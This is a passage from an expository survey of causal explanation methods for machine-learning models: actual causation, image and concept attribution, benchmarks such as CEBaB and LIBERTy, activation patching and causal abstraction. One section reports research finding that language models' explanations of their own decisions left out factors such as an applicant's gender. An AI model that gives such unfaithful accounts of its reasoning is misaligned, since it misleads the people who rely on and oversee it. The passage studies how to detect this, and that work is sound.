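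Beckers defines an actual cause as part of a sufficient explanation with nothing superfluous in it, provided there is an alternative value that would not have served at least as well. Suppose a fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out before the building burns down. The fire is sufficient for the building's survival as long as the sprinklers work, but the absence of a fire would have been sufficient without relying on them. The fire is therefore not an actual cause of the survival, so the definition does not support lighting fires to protect buildings.

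Low income and a missed payment are each sufficient for the overdetermined refusal, so each is an actual cause under this definition, as under the earlier Halpern-Pearl versions. But both have to change in the counterfactual explanation. The applicant needs to know both results, since someone who hears only that low income caused the refusal may raise their income and be refused again because of the missed payment.

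Auditors can miss discrimination for the same reason that the but-for test misses the low income. Beckers describes a company where one manager rejects every religious applicant and another rejects everyone else. Changing an applicant's religion never changes the result, so auditors who rely on the but-for test find nothing wrong. Religion is still an actual cause of each rejection, through the manager who made it.

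Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model. The distinctions also disappear if the inputs do not affect one another. Beckers proves that sufficient values then remain sufficient no matter how someone changes the other inputs.

### Searching an image

Finding actual causes is hard even when the model is known. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. For a set of variables, the problem is complete for the class Dᴾ, because it requires both finding a suitable W and proving that no smaller set is a cause. Deciding causation under the earlier definitions is even harder.

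In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) define an explanation as a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output across a chosen range of cases and includes part of an actual cause. They prove that the last requirement is always met if the pixels do not affect one another, can take any combination of values and can produce some other output. An algorithm then needs to search only for minimal sufficient sets of pixels. An image may have several, such as a cat's ears and nose or its tail and hind paws.

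Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, turn this into a tool called ReX, which needs only the classifier's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into four random rectangles and classify it with every combination of them masked.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be masked before the label depends on this one.
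3. Divide the rectangles that matter into four again, and repeat until they contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have equal responsibility.
4. Average the results over 20 random starting divisions and rank the pixels.
5. Add pixels to a masked image in that order until the original label returns.

The number of classifications ReX needs grows only linearly with the number of pixels, and an explanation takes about six seconds. In exchange for this speed, the final set is sufficient but may not be minimal. With the ResNet50 network on ImageNet photographs, ReX's explanations covered 3.3 per cent of the image on average, compared with 6.5 per cent for LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs near the input, and 67 per cent for a version of SHAP. With a vision transformer, ReX's explanations grew to 17 per cent. Comparing sizes somewhat favours ReX, because it is the only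 tool in the comparison designed to find small sufficient sets. A more independent test used photographs with black patches that left the label unchanged. With ResNet50, 97 per cent of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other tools.

Researchers disagree about whether pixels are causally independent. Chockler and Halpern suggest that some may be causally connected and that good explanations must account for this. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues answer that a classifier works on data, and covering part of a photograph does not change the remaining pixels. Their argument, like Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal averaging, holds for the numbers that enter the program but not for the objects in the picture.

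### Inputs that affect one another

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) keeps the full modified definition for tabular data. It combines a trained network with a known SCM of the network's binary inputs. In its example, a network gives a loan applicant with high expenses and negative cash flow a default risk of 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5. High expenses are a cause, since removing them lowers the risk to 0.41. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only when the applicant's lack of unsecured debt is held fixed. Otherwise, in this applicant's circumstances, removing the negative cash flow would create such debt and keep the risk high.

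An exhaustive search has to consider up to 3ⁿ cases for n variables, because each variable may belong to X, belong to W or follow its equation. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm leaves many of these choices open and calculates a range that must contain every resulting prediction. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the algorithm can decide all those cases at once. If not, it fixes one more choice and calculates the range again. It finds every minimal cause without approximation.

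The algorithm was tested on random SCMs, with nine runs for each size and a limit of 180 seconds. At 20 variables, its median time was 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for brute force. It finished every run with up to 28 variables, taking a median of 34.5 seconds at that size, but finished no runs with 34 variables. Of the completed runs, 69 per cent had more than one minimal cause. Treating the inputs as independent recovered only a third of the true minimal causes.

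They also used an SCM built from the regulations of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, to explain a network that flags households for a review of possible benefit errors. For 11 flagged households, finding the causes took a median of 4.6 seconds. Ignoring the dependencies in the SCM raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the causes found that way were spurious under the SCM. Even 23 causes are too many for most people to use, so a complete list may suit an auditor better than a household.

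Yaacov and colleagues study process monitors, which use the events so far to predict how a case, such as a hospital stay or a loan application, will end. Each event may affect all later ones, and the equations are unknown, so their tool, AC4PM, trains a simulator on past cases and generates 100 alternatives to the case in question. When an alternative gets a different prediction, the tool finds its shortest opening sequence that is always followed by that prediction in the available data. The events that differ from the original case up to that point are a candidate cause, which the tool discards if a smaller set also changed the prediction.

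They compared AC4PM with LIME and SHAP on 22 datasets, running each method ten times on each of ten cases. When the monitor was a neural network, AC4PM gave more stable explanations than LIME on 17 datasets and shorter ones on 21. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets and gave shorter explanations than AC4PM on 4 of the other 10. AC4PM took 0.03 to 571 seconds per explanation, and LIME took at most 29. These tests do not show that the causes were correct. The simulated cases may not have the same noise as the original case, so they are not strictly counterfactuals. Because the tool never holds any variables fixed, it would also miss a cause like Alice's gender.

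Urbaniak and colleagues keep W but sample it at random instead of searching every possibility. They score a candidate by the average effect of changing it, over many choices of W and of alternative values. In their benchmark, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, while sampling handled between 73 and 145 variables within an hour and was still right 85 per cent of the time with 89 variables. Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only with a rare choice of W, and the analyst has to choose the sampling probabilities.

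### Choosing the variables and deciding what is normal

The main difficulty with actual causation is that two correct models of the same decision can give different causes. Halpern demonstrates this with a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started, and the overdetermined loan has the same structure. The bank refuses the same applicants in all three models below.

| Variables added to L, M and R | Equation for refusal | Actual causes (modified definition) |
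|---|---|---|
| None | R = max(L, M) | L and M together |
| P: missed payment, income not low | R = max(L, P) | L alone |
| P; Q: low income, no missed payment; B: both | R = max(P, Q, B) | L by itself and M by itself |

In the second model, P is actually 0. Holding it there and changing L to 0 prevents the refusal, but no change to M can. Halpern considers this result desirable, because including P in the model implies an interest in how the refusal came about. The second model correctly describes a bank that checks income first and stops there, without looking at the payment record. This defence works if someone can look up the order of checks in the code. It is weaker for a trained network that has no such steps, where the analyst's choice of variables can change which inputs count as causes.

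Judgements about what is normal create another problem. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people disagree, because the assassin would not have added poison without the antidote.

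Yet with Alice's bad credit taken as given, her case has the same equations as the bodyguard's. Being a woman corresponds to the antidote, not having failed a check to the poison, and refusal to survival. A definition that uses only the equations must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, which seems right for Alice and wrong for the bodyguard. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already concluded that equations are not enough, and added a theory of what is normal. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock later developed a version that ignores any alternative less normal than what actually happened. This excludes the alternative in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote being present. Keeping the verdict on Alice requires arguing that a man with bad credit who has not failed a check is normal enough to consider, and nothing in the equations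 supports that.

Halpern's general reply is that nobody can prove a definition of causation right, so the test is whether it is useful. For machine learning, it helps that researchers can base "normal" on data. Yaacov and colleagues consider only sequences of events that the process could produce. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that finds no tumour in a brain scan. Because tumours are rare, almost any single pixel could count as a good explanation for that output. They suggest calculating the probabilities from patients whose doctors suspected a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the likely tumour sites, but someone still has to decide which patients belong in the comparison.

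## Measuring the effect of human concepts on a prediction

A small patch of pixels may be enough to reproduce a classifier's answer without showing which feature of the patch matters. If the patch covers a man's hair, the cause could be the colour, the length or the edge of a hat. Single words have the same weakness, since there are many ways for a reviewer to say that dinner was bad. People usually want causes in terms of concepts, which are attributes such as grey hair or food quality that a person recognises in the image or text, although no single input of f, such as a pixel or word, contains them.

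In an SCM, concepts are causes of the input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, write the SCM for an image I as

(C₀, …, C_k) = h(ε_C) and I = g(C₀, …, C_k, ε_I),

where h produces the concepts, which may be correlated, g turns them into an image, and the two noise terms are independent. The causal concept effect of a concept that is either present or absent is

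CaCE(C₀, f) = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

The definition also works for text. If f predicts a restaurant's star rating from a review, the effect of food quality is the average change in the prediction when we set the food to good instead of bad. Comparing reviews that happen to describe good food with those that describe bad food would give a different number, because restaurants with good food tend to have good service too.

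### Credit for a correlated concept

Goyal and colleagues imagine street photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. To put numbers on this, suppose half the photographs contain a bicycle, and a car appears in 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. A bicycle detector f gives 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there is not, and it ignores cars. Its average outputs are then

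- with a car: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82;
- without a car: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Editing a car into or out of a photograph would never change the output, so the causal concept effect of cars is zero. Yet the difference of 0.64 makes cars look almost as important as bicycles, whose true effect is 0.8.

Goyal and colleagues found the same error in trained networks. They drew pictures of a single red or green bar and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They could redraw any bar in the other colour, and this exact intervention gave them the true effect of colour. When 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical ones were red, the network ignored colour and the true effect was 0.00, but the average outputs for red and green bars differed by 0.21. TCAV, a method that looks for a concept's direction in the network's activations, gave colour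 a score of 0.76. That score is the share of images in which moving along the direction raises the output, so its size can't be compared with the other two numbers, but it is still misleading because the network ignores colour.

Ordinary photographs are harder to redraw, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that here generates images from a concept label, a class label and random numbers. Changing only the concept label gives a pair of images to feed to f. When 99 per cent of horizontal bars and 1 per cent of vertical bars were red, this method estimated the effect of colour at 0.59, close to the true effect of 0.58. A second version, which starts from a real image and regenerates it with the other concept label, put the effect at only 0.30.

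This approach has a weakness: the generator learns from the same correlated data as f, so it may add a car when it is meant to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class label itself has a large estimated effect and that a random dummy label has almost none. Failing either check is a bad sign, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong. For photographs of celebrities, they had no true effect to compare with, so they used edits made by another image generator, StarGAN, instead. The two generators gave roughly the same effect for blonde hair, but StarGAN's edits only model an intervention, and both generators could share the same mistake.

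### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

People can also make the edits. For the benchmark *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same. The aspects are food, service, ambience and noise, and each can be positive, negative or absent from the review. The edits brought the total from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The majority judgement of the edited aspect matched the goal of the edit in 99 per cent of cases.

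The individual causal concept effect for a review is f's output for the edited version minus its output for the original. The table shows the average effects of changing an aspect from negative to positive, both on the workers' ratings and on the predictions of BERT, a language model the researchers fine-tuned to predict those ratings.

| Aspect | Change in workers' rating | Change in BERT's prediction |
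|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned. The concepts are in the same order in both, but BERT's response to service is about 45 per cent larger than the workers'.

They then tested how well explanation methods could estimate the effect for each review without seeing the edited version. A very simple baseline found another real review that appeared to have the desired combination of aspects, then subtracted f's output for the original from its output for the substitute. Of six published methods, only two matched this baseline on at least one of three measures of error. The comparison favored the baseline, which used the direction of the change and a prediction of every aspect, while TCAV and some of the others used neither. Even so, a method that cannot beat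 this baseline is not much use for estimating these effects.

The outputs of f in this benchmark are real measurements, but the edited review is a worker's guess at what the diner would have written. Workers are also told to keep everything else the same, so the benchmark covers only direct effects. If rude service would have made the diner enjoy the food less, the edited review leaves that out.

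### Getting the order right

Someone checking a hiring model may not need the exact effect of gender, only whether it is larger than the effect of experience. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, call an explanation method S order-faithful if, for any two concept changes,

E[S(change 1)] > E[S(change 2)] exactly when CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2).

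The scores can be on any scale, so for BERT, scores of 10 for food and 3 for service would be in the right order. In the street photographs, the difference between average outputs correctly ranks bicycles above cars, but it would also wrongly rank cars above an uncorrelated concept with a true effect of 0.1.

Gat and colleagues prove that no method based only on observed data can always get the order of effects right. Adding a hidden confounder can reverse the order of two effects without changing the texts. The method then gives the same scores in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. This proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals give the same average prediction as the true intervention, which a language model's edits do only if they change the right things.

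To generate counterfactuals, they prompt a language model with instructions taken from a causal graph. The prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed. It can also allow mediators to change if the user wants the total effect. This takes time and money for every explanation, so they developed a cheaper alternative called matching, which looks for a suitable existing text and can be up to 1,000 times faster.

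Suppose a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter, and we want to change the service to good. Gat and colleagues train an encoder, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to rank other texts by similarity to this review. It should rank the same review with a friendly waiter first, then a different review with good food, decor and service, then a version of the original with the wrong aspect changed, and finally an unrelated review.

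On CEBaB, ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.32 without any examples in the prompt, compared with 0.52 for the trained matching method, 0.58 for the simple baseline and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review. Adding the human-written counterfactuals to the texts available for matching reduced the matching method's error to 0.09, so its main problem was a shortage of good matches. Averaging over ten matches or ten edits improved every method.

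In a test on another task, GPT-4 rewrote political tweets as if, for example, a teenager or a farmer had written them. ChatGPT's edits again had a lower average error than matching, 0.39 against 0.59. But GPT-4 also wrote the counterfactuals that served as ground truth, so the lower error may be partly due to two related models editing in similar ways.

### Texts written from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid guessing at the counterfactual by writing the SCM themselves. They built three datasets, about nurses' risk of workplace violence, diseases described in forum posts, and the quality of job applicants. Each SCM has at least eight concepts. It generates a text and its counterfactual in four steps:

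1. Draw the noise and calculate the value of each concept.
2. Choose a template for the text and a persona for its writer, and have GPT-4o write a text of about 300 words that expresses the concepts.
3. Set one concept to a new value, keep all the noise, and recalculate the concepts it affects.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona.

The template and persona count as noise, and GPT-4o generates text without random sampling, because otherwise the second text could differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the job data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can also change the education in the text. Unlike CEBaB, the benchmark therefore measures total effects.

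This reversed the earlier result. The table gives average errors on both benchmarks, where lower is better, and order-faithfulness on LIBERTy, where 1 is perfect. The models being explained differ between the benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| How the method gets the changed text | Error, CEBaB | Error, LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness, LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model edits the original | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
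| Another text with the same predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| The most similar text, by a general encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| The most similar text, by an encoder trained to predict the outcome | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

An order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what guessing would achieve. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they and the crowdworkers both make the smallest edit that fits the instruction. On LIBERTy, a good edit has to follow equations that the language model does not have access to, whereas the texts available for matching come from the same SCM as the correct answers. The benchmarks also measure different effects, which may explain part of the difference. A method that accurately estimates the effect of a minimal edit may not do so for a change and everything that would follow from it. The encoder trained on the outcome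 did no better than random choice on CEBaB but was the best method on LIBERTy, so a method's result on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its result on the other.

Here the ground truth comes from an intervention, but on a synthetic process. Toker and colleagues argue that the SCM need not match the real world, because the aim is to explain f, and f's output depends only on the text, not on how it was produced. This is right about the measured effects, but the best method on texts by GPT-4o may not be the best on texts by people.

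The same pairs of texts can show how sensitive a model is to a concept. For job applicants, GPT-4o's predictions changed less with race, gender and age than the true outcomes in the SCM did. Toker and colleagues attribute this to training against bias. But in the workplace violence data, GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than any of the four other models, and more than the SCM justified.

### The wording changes too

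Editing a concept can also test a language model's explanations of its own decisions. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

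Matton and colleagues' general method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question and edit them one at a time. The effect of a concept is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original model's answers after and before the edit. They then calculate the correlation between these effects and how often the model's explanations imply that each concept mattered. In a test of social bias, the explanations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out the influence of safety measures. The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others.

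Even an edit that meets this assumption changes the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it did so 14.1 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. As with the "effect of obesity", the effect of gender is poorly defined if different ways of making the change give different results.

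Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this test to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant. The test can still detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

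Gender may have an effect even if swapping it changes answers no more often than paraphrasing does. Paraphrases might move answers in random directions while gender moves them consistently in one, so Yang and colleagues also recommend estimating the direction of the effect where possible. The nursing example shows such a direction, because the preference stayed with the woman when the genders were swapped. Kullback–Leibler divergence does not show which way answers moved, so a large value could come from the wording alone.

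### An SCM over the concepts

Many of these methods change one concept and leave the others alone, but concepts can cause one another. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine an SCM of the concepts, a generator that turns concepts into inputs, and the classifier. Their main measure is the probability of sufficiency,

P(ŷ would be ŷ′ under do(z = z′) | x, ŷ),

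where x is the input, ŷ is the actual prediction, ŷ′ is a different one, and z′ is a new value for the concept z. It gives the probability that changing the concept would have been enough to change the prediction.

One experiment used photographs of celebrities. A classifier had correctly labelled a woman as young, and the question was whether it would have labelled her old if she had been old. In the SCM, age affects grey hair and glasses. A generated picture of her as an older woman without either was still labelled "young", but adding grey hair, glasses or both changed the label to "old". The probability that the classifier would have labelled her old is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair, glasses or both. Under the SCM, this probability is 0.121. If the concepts did not affect one another, it would be zero.

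Bjøru and colleagues also studied a classifier that judged attractiveness, using young women without makeup whom it had labelled unattractive. The probability that adding makeup would be sufficient to change the label was 0.410 under the SCM, and 0.353 if makeup affected no other concept. The SCM's figure is higher because makeup can also make a nose look more pointed. They then calculated how much this figure depended on their choice of equations, and found that it ranged from 0.401 to 0.442 across all equations compatible with the data and the graph.

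That range does not cover errors in the graph or the generator. A language model chose the direction of many of the arrows, including one from gender to smiling that Bjøru and colleagues consider debatable. They checked the generator, StarGAN, only by looking at its pictures. Grey hair was sufficient to make a young-looking person "old" with probability 0.318, but the pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have influenced the classifier. They also warn that the generator can make a face look younger while changing something else, which may explain why adding stubble to young women labelled unattractive made them "attractive" with probability 0.139. Only the classifier's response is measured, since both the concepts and the pictures come from models of an intervention.

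### Removing objects and editing signals

Deleting something from a photograph requires fewer assumptions. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to name the things in a picture. A second program finds the pixels belonging to each thing, and a third removes the thing and fills the gap with plausible background. OCCAM takes the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence as that concept's contribution. The method needs only the classifier's outputs and no fixed list of concepts. Russo and colleagues report moderate improvements over earlier concept-based methods on two collections of images.

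The edit is a real intervention on the input, but without an SCM we can't tell what else would have changed. The size of the edit also affects the result. In one example, a summary of results for a type of bird states that the classifier relies more on concepts such as "parrot" and "plumage" than on the beak or eyes. But removing the parrot removes the whole bird, so a large drop is to be expected. The system records the area of each deletion, which would allow a fairer comparison.

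Time series, such as medical or energy readings, often have no obvious objects to delete. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each series into a few features from a large learned set and then reconstructs it. The method treats these features as concepts, although they may not correspond to real causes. To estimate a feature's effect, it changes that feature, reconstructs the series and runs f on the result. The paper reports better explanations than existing methods across eight datasets.

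Oublal and colleagues also prove that their method is order-faithful if the predictions for the edited series are close enough to those under the true intervention. If each estimated effect is off by less than ε, the order of two effects is guaranteed to be correct when they differ by at least 2ε. For the BERT model of restaurant reviews, the effects of food and service differ by 0.48 stars, so their order is guaranteed if each error is below 0.24. Service and ambience differ by only 0.15, so the errors have to be below 0.075 for the same guarantee. For a real time series, nobody has observed the true intervention, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether the error is small enough.

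## Intervening on the inside of a neural network

Anyone who has the weights of a trained network can rerun it with one part changed, which is impossible with a real event such as a dinner. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated such a network as an SCM but removed its hidden units. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for understandable algorithms inside networks, keep the hidden units and call their values activations. The code contains every equation of this SCM, and the input takes the place of the noise. The intervention do(H = h) means overwriting the activation H with h partway through a run, then computing the later layers from the new value.

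Researchers can measure and set every small variable in a neural network exactly, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast with studying the weather, brains or economies. In one sense, we therefore already know all the causal facts about a network. But these facts are about huge numbers of weights and activations, and a person can't tell from them what the network is doing. Geiger and colleagues want to know when a simple algorithm, with variables a person understands, faithfully describes the same mechanism.

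### Tracing an effect through one part

Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a particular part of the network. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used it to study gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the relative increase in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

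To find out how much of this passes through one neuron, they mix the two runs. Let y(u, z) be the ratio when the network reads sentence u and the neuron has the value z, and let z(u) be the value the neuron takes by itself for that sentence. Then

- total effect = y(man, z(man)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1;
- direct effect = y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1;
- indirect effect = y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse, z(nurse)) − 1.

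To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues change the sentence but keep the neuron at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the sentence the same and give the neuron the value it would have had with "man". They average each effect over many sentences. One more run of the network produces these mixed cases, which never occur in medicine because no patient takes a drug while a side effect stays as it would have been without the drug.

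They applied the same method to attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. In these tests the model had to continue a sentence in which "she" could refer to either a nurse or a farmer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing all of them. The other 134 may still contribute, because many heads reduced the effect and could have cancelled the contributions of others. On the sentences about professions, the total effect was 112 for the trained network and 0.12 for a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

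Copying an activation from one run into another is known as activation patching, and it works for any behaviour that a number can measure. A sentiment classifier makes a simple hypothetical example:

1. Run the classifier on "The soup was delicious" and save the activations. Suppose the log-odds of a positive label are 4.
2. Run it on "The soup was disgusting". Suppose the log-odds are −4.
3. Run the second sentence again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the first run. Suppose the log-odds are now 2.4.
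4. Calculate how much of the difference the patch restored: (2.4 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 80 per cent.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every part gives a map of where the difference between the two sentences matters.

### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

Overwriting part of a network can change the output even if that part isn't necessary for the original output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, using two hidden units, A and B, that both compute x + y. Its output is max(A, B) + z. For the input 1, 2, 3, both units are 3 and the output is 6. Overwriting A with 9 raises the output to 12, but overwriting A with 0 leaves it at 6, because B is still 3. As with the overdetermined loan refusal, neither unit counts as a cause under the but-for test.

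If the output were min(A, B) + z, the results would be reversed. Putting 9 into A would change nothing, while putting 0 into A would lower the output to 3. A researcher who patches in only one direction would therefore detect A's effect in only one of the two networks.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn that people often describe a part that is enough to change a behaviour as "the" mechanism for it. They support an earlier recommendation to patch in both directions, from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that doesn't and back again. Patching both ways is an improvement, but in the first network it would still suggest that A is unnecessary without revealing why. To find the backup, someone has to disable A and B together, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the network's size.

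### Swapping a partial sum

Patching shows that a part matters, but not what it represents. An interchange intervention tests a specific hypothesis about that. Suppose someone says that a network computes (x + y) + z and that its activation H holds x + y. We can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, the base input. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6, the source input, and save H. If the hypothesis is right, H now represents 9.
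3. Run the base input again, but put in H from the source run.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives 9 + 3 = 12, and compare.

The network passes this test if it outputs 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect. If H held the sum of all three numbers, we would expect 15, and if it held only one of them, the output would be 9.

But an output of 12 does not prove that H stores x + y, because the swap would also give 1 + 11 = 12 if H stored y + z. The source input 4, 5, 10 separates the two hypotheses, because a network that stores x + y still outputs 12, while one that stores y + z outputs 1 + 15 = 16. Because one successful swap is weak evidence, researchers test many pairs of inputs.

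Causal abstraction turns this into a general definition. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network, with a map τ from that part's activations to the variable's values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result with τ always gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses this condition to define when an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network under a particular alignment.

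Networks trained on complex tasks rarely satisfy the definition perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For one variable V that corresponds to an activation H, it is

accuracy = (1/n²) Σ 1{N(b, H ← H(s)) = A(b, V ← V(s))},

where the sum runs over all pairs of a base input b and a source input s from a set of n inputs. N is the network's output, A is the algorithm's output, and the arrow marks the swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the version for several variables, each of which can come from a different source. For larger sets of inputs, researchers usually estimate the accuracy from a random sample of pairs.

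A network can give all the right answers and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs that was correct on all four combinations but had an interchange accuracy of 81.25 per cent. The algorithm has two intermediate variables and there are 16 ordered pairs of combinations, which makes 32 swaps, and the network failed 6 of them. Further training on the swaps raised the accuracy to 100 per cent without changing the network's answers. Correct answers therefore don't show which algorithm a network uses, but developers can train it towards the one they want.

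### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network may achieve perfect interchange accuracy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched in two ways. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, which are subnetworks that reproduce the correct outputs when run alone, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. The circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

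They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations could represent the algorithms' intermediate variables. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This second result is more troubling, because interchange accuracy tests the effects of interventions, whereas the logic-gate interpretations only have to fit the activations.

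Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

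These networks are tiny, and large networks trained on rich data might have fewer valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that this is possible but want to see it demonstrated. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should make an explanation false. They think stricter criteria might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

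A single explanation may also be unnecessary if all the candidates make the same predictions about what people want to do with the network. In the XOR example, any of the 85 circuits is enough for someone who wants only the correct output, but anyone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting a circuit needs to know about the others.

### Variables spread over several neurons

So far H has been a single activation, but networks often spread one variable over several neurons. Let s = x + y, and suppose two neurons hold n₁ = 2s + z and n₂ = 2z − s. The network computes its output as (3n₁ + n₂)/5, which equals s + z. The neurons hold 9 and 3 for the base input 1, 2, 3, and 24 and 3 for the source input 4, 5, 6. Copying n₁ from the source gives an output of 15 and copying n₂ gives 6, so neither neuron passes the test.

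The variable can still be recovered from the neurons, since s = (2n₁ − n₂)/5 and z = (n₁ + 2n₂)/5. If we convert the neurons into s and z, replace s = 3 with s = 9, and convert back, the neurons hold 21 and −3 and the output is 12. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the general procedure, which is to apply a reversible function, make the swap, and then apply the inverse. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns the function by adjusting a rotation of the activations until as many swaps as possible give the algorithm's answer.

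The search can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose that n₁ = s + z, n₂ = s − z, and the output is n₁ alone. At this layer, the network has already finished adding and never uses n₂ again. But s = (n₁ + n₂)/2 and z = (n₁ − n₂)/2, so we can again convert to s and z, swap s and convert back. The output is 12, and the network's output matches the algorithm's for every other pair of inputs too. Interchange accuracy is 100 per cent even though the later layers do not use x + y, because the swap moves information from n₂, which is unused, into n₁, which determines the output.

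Makelov and colleagues warned similarly in 2023 that interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in part that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. In the example, swapping s does reliably control the output, but deleting n₂ to stop the network from using x + y would change nothing.

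### Maps that do the work themselves

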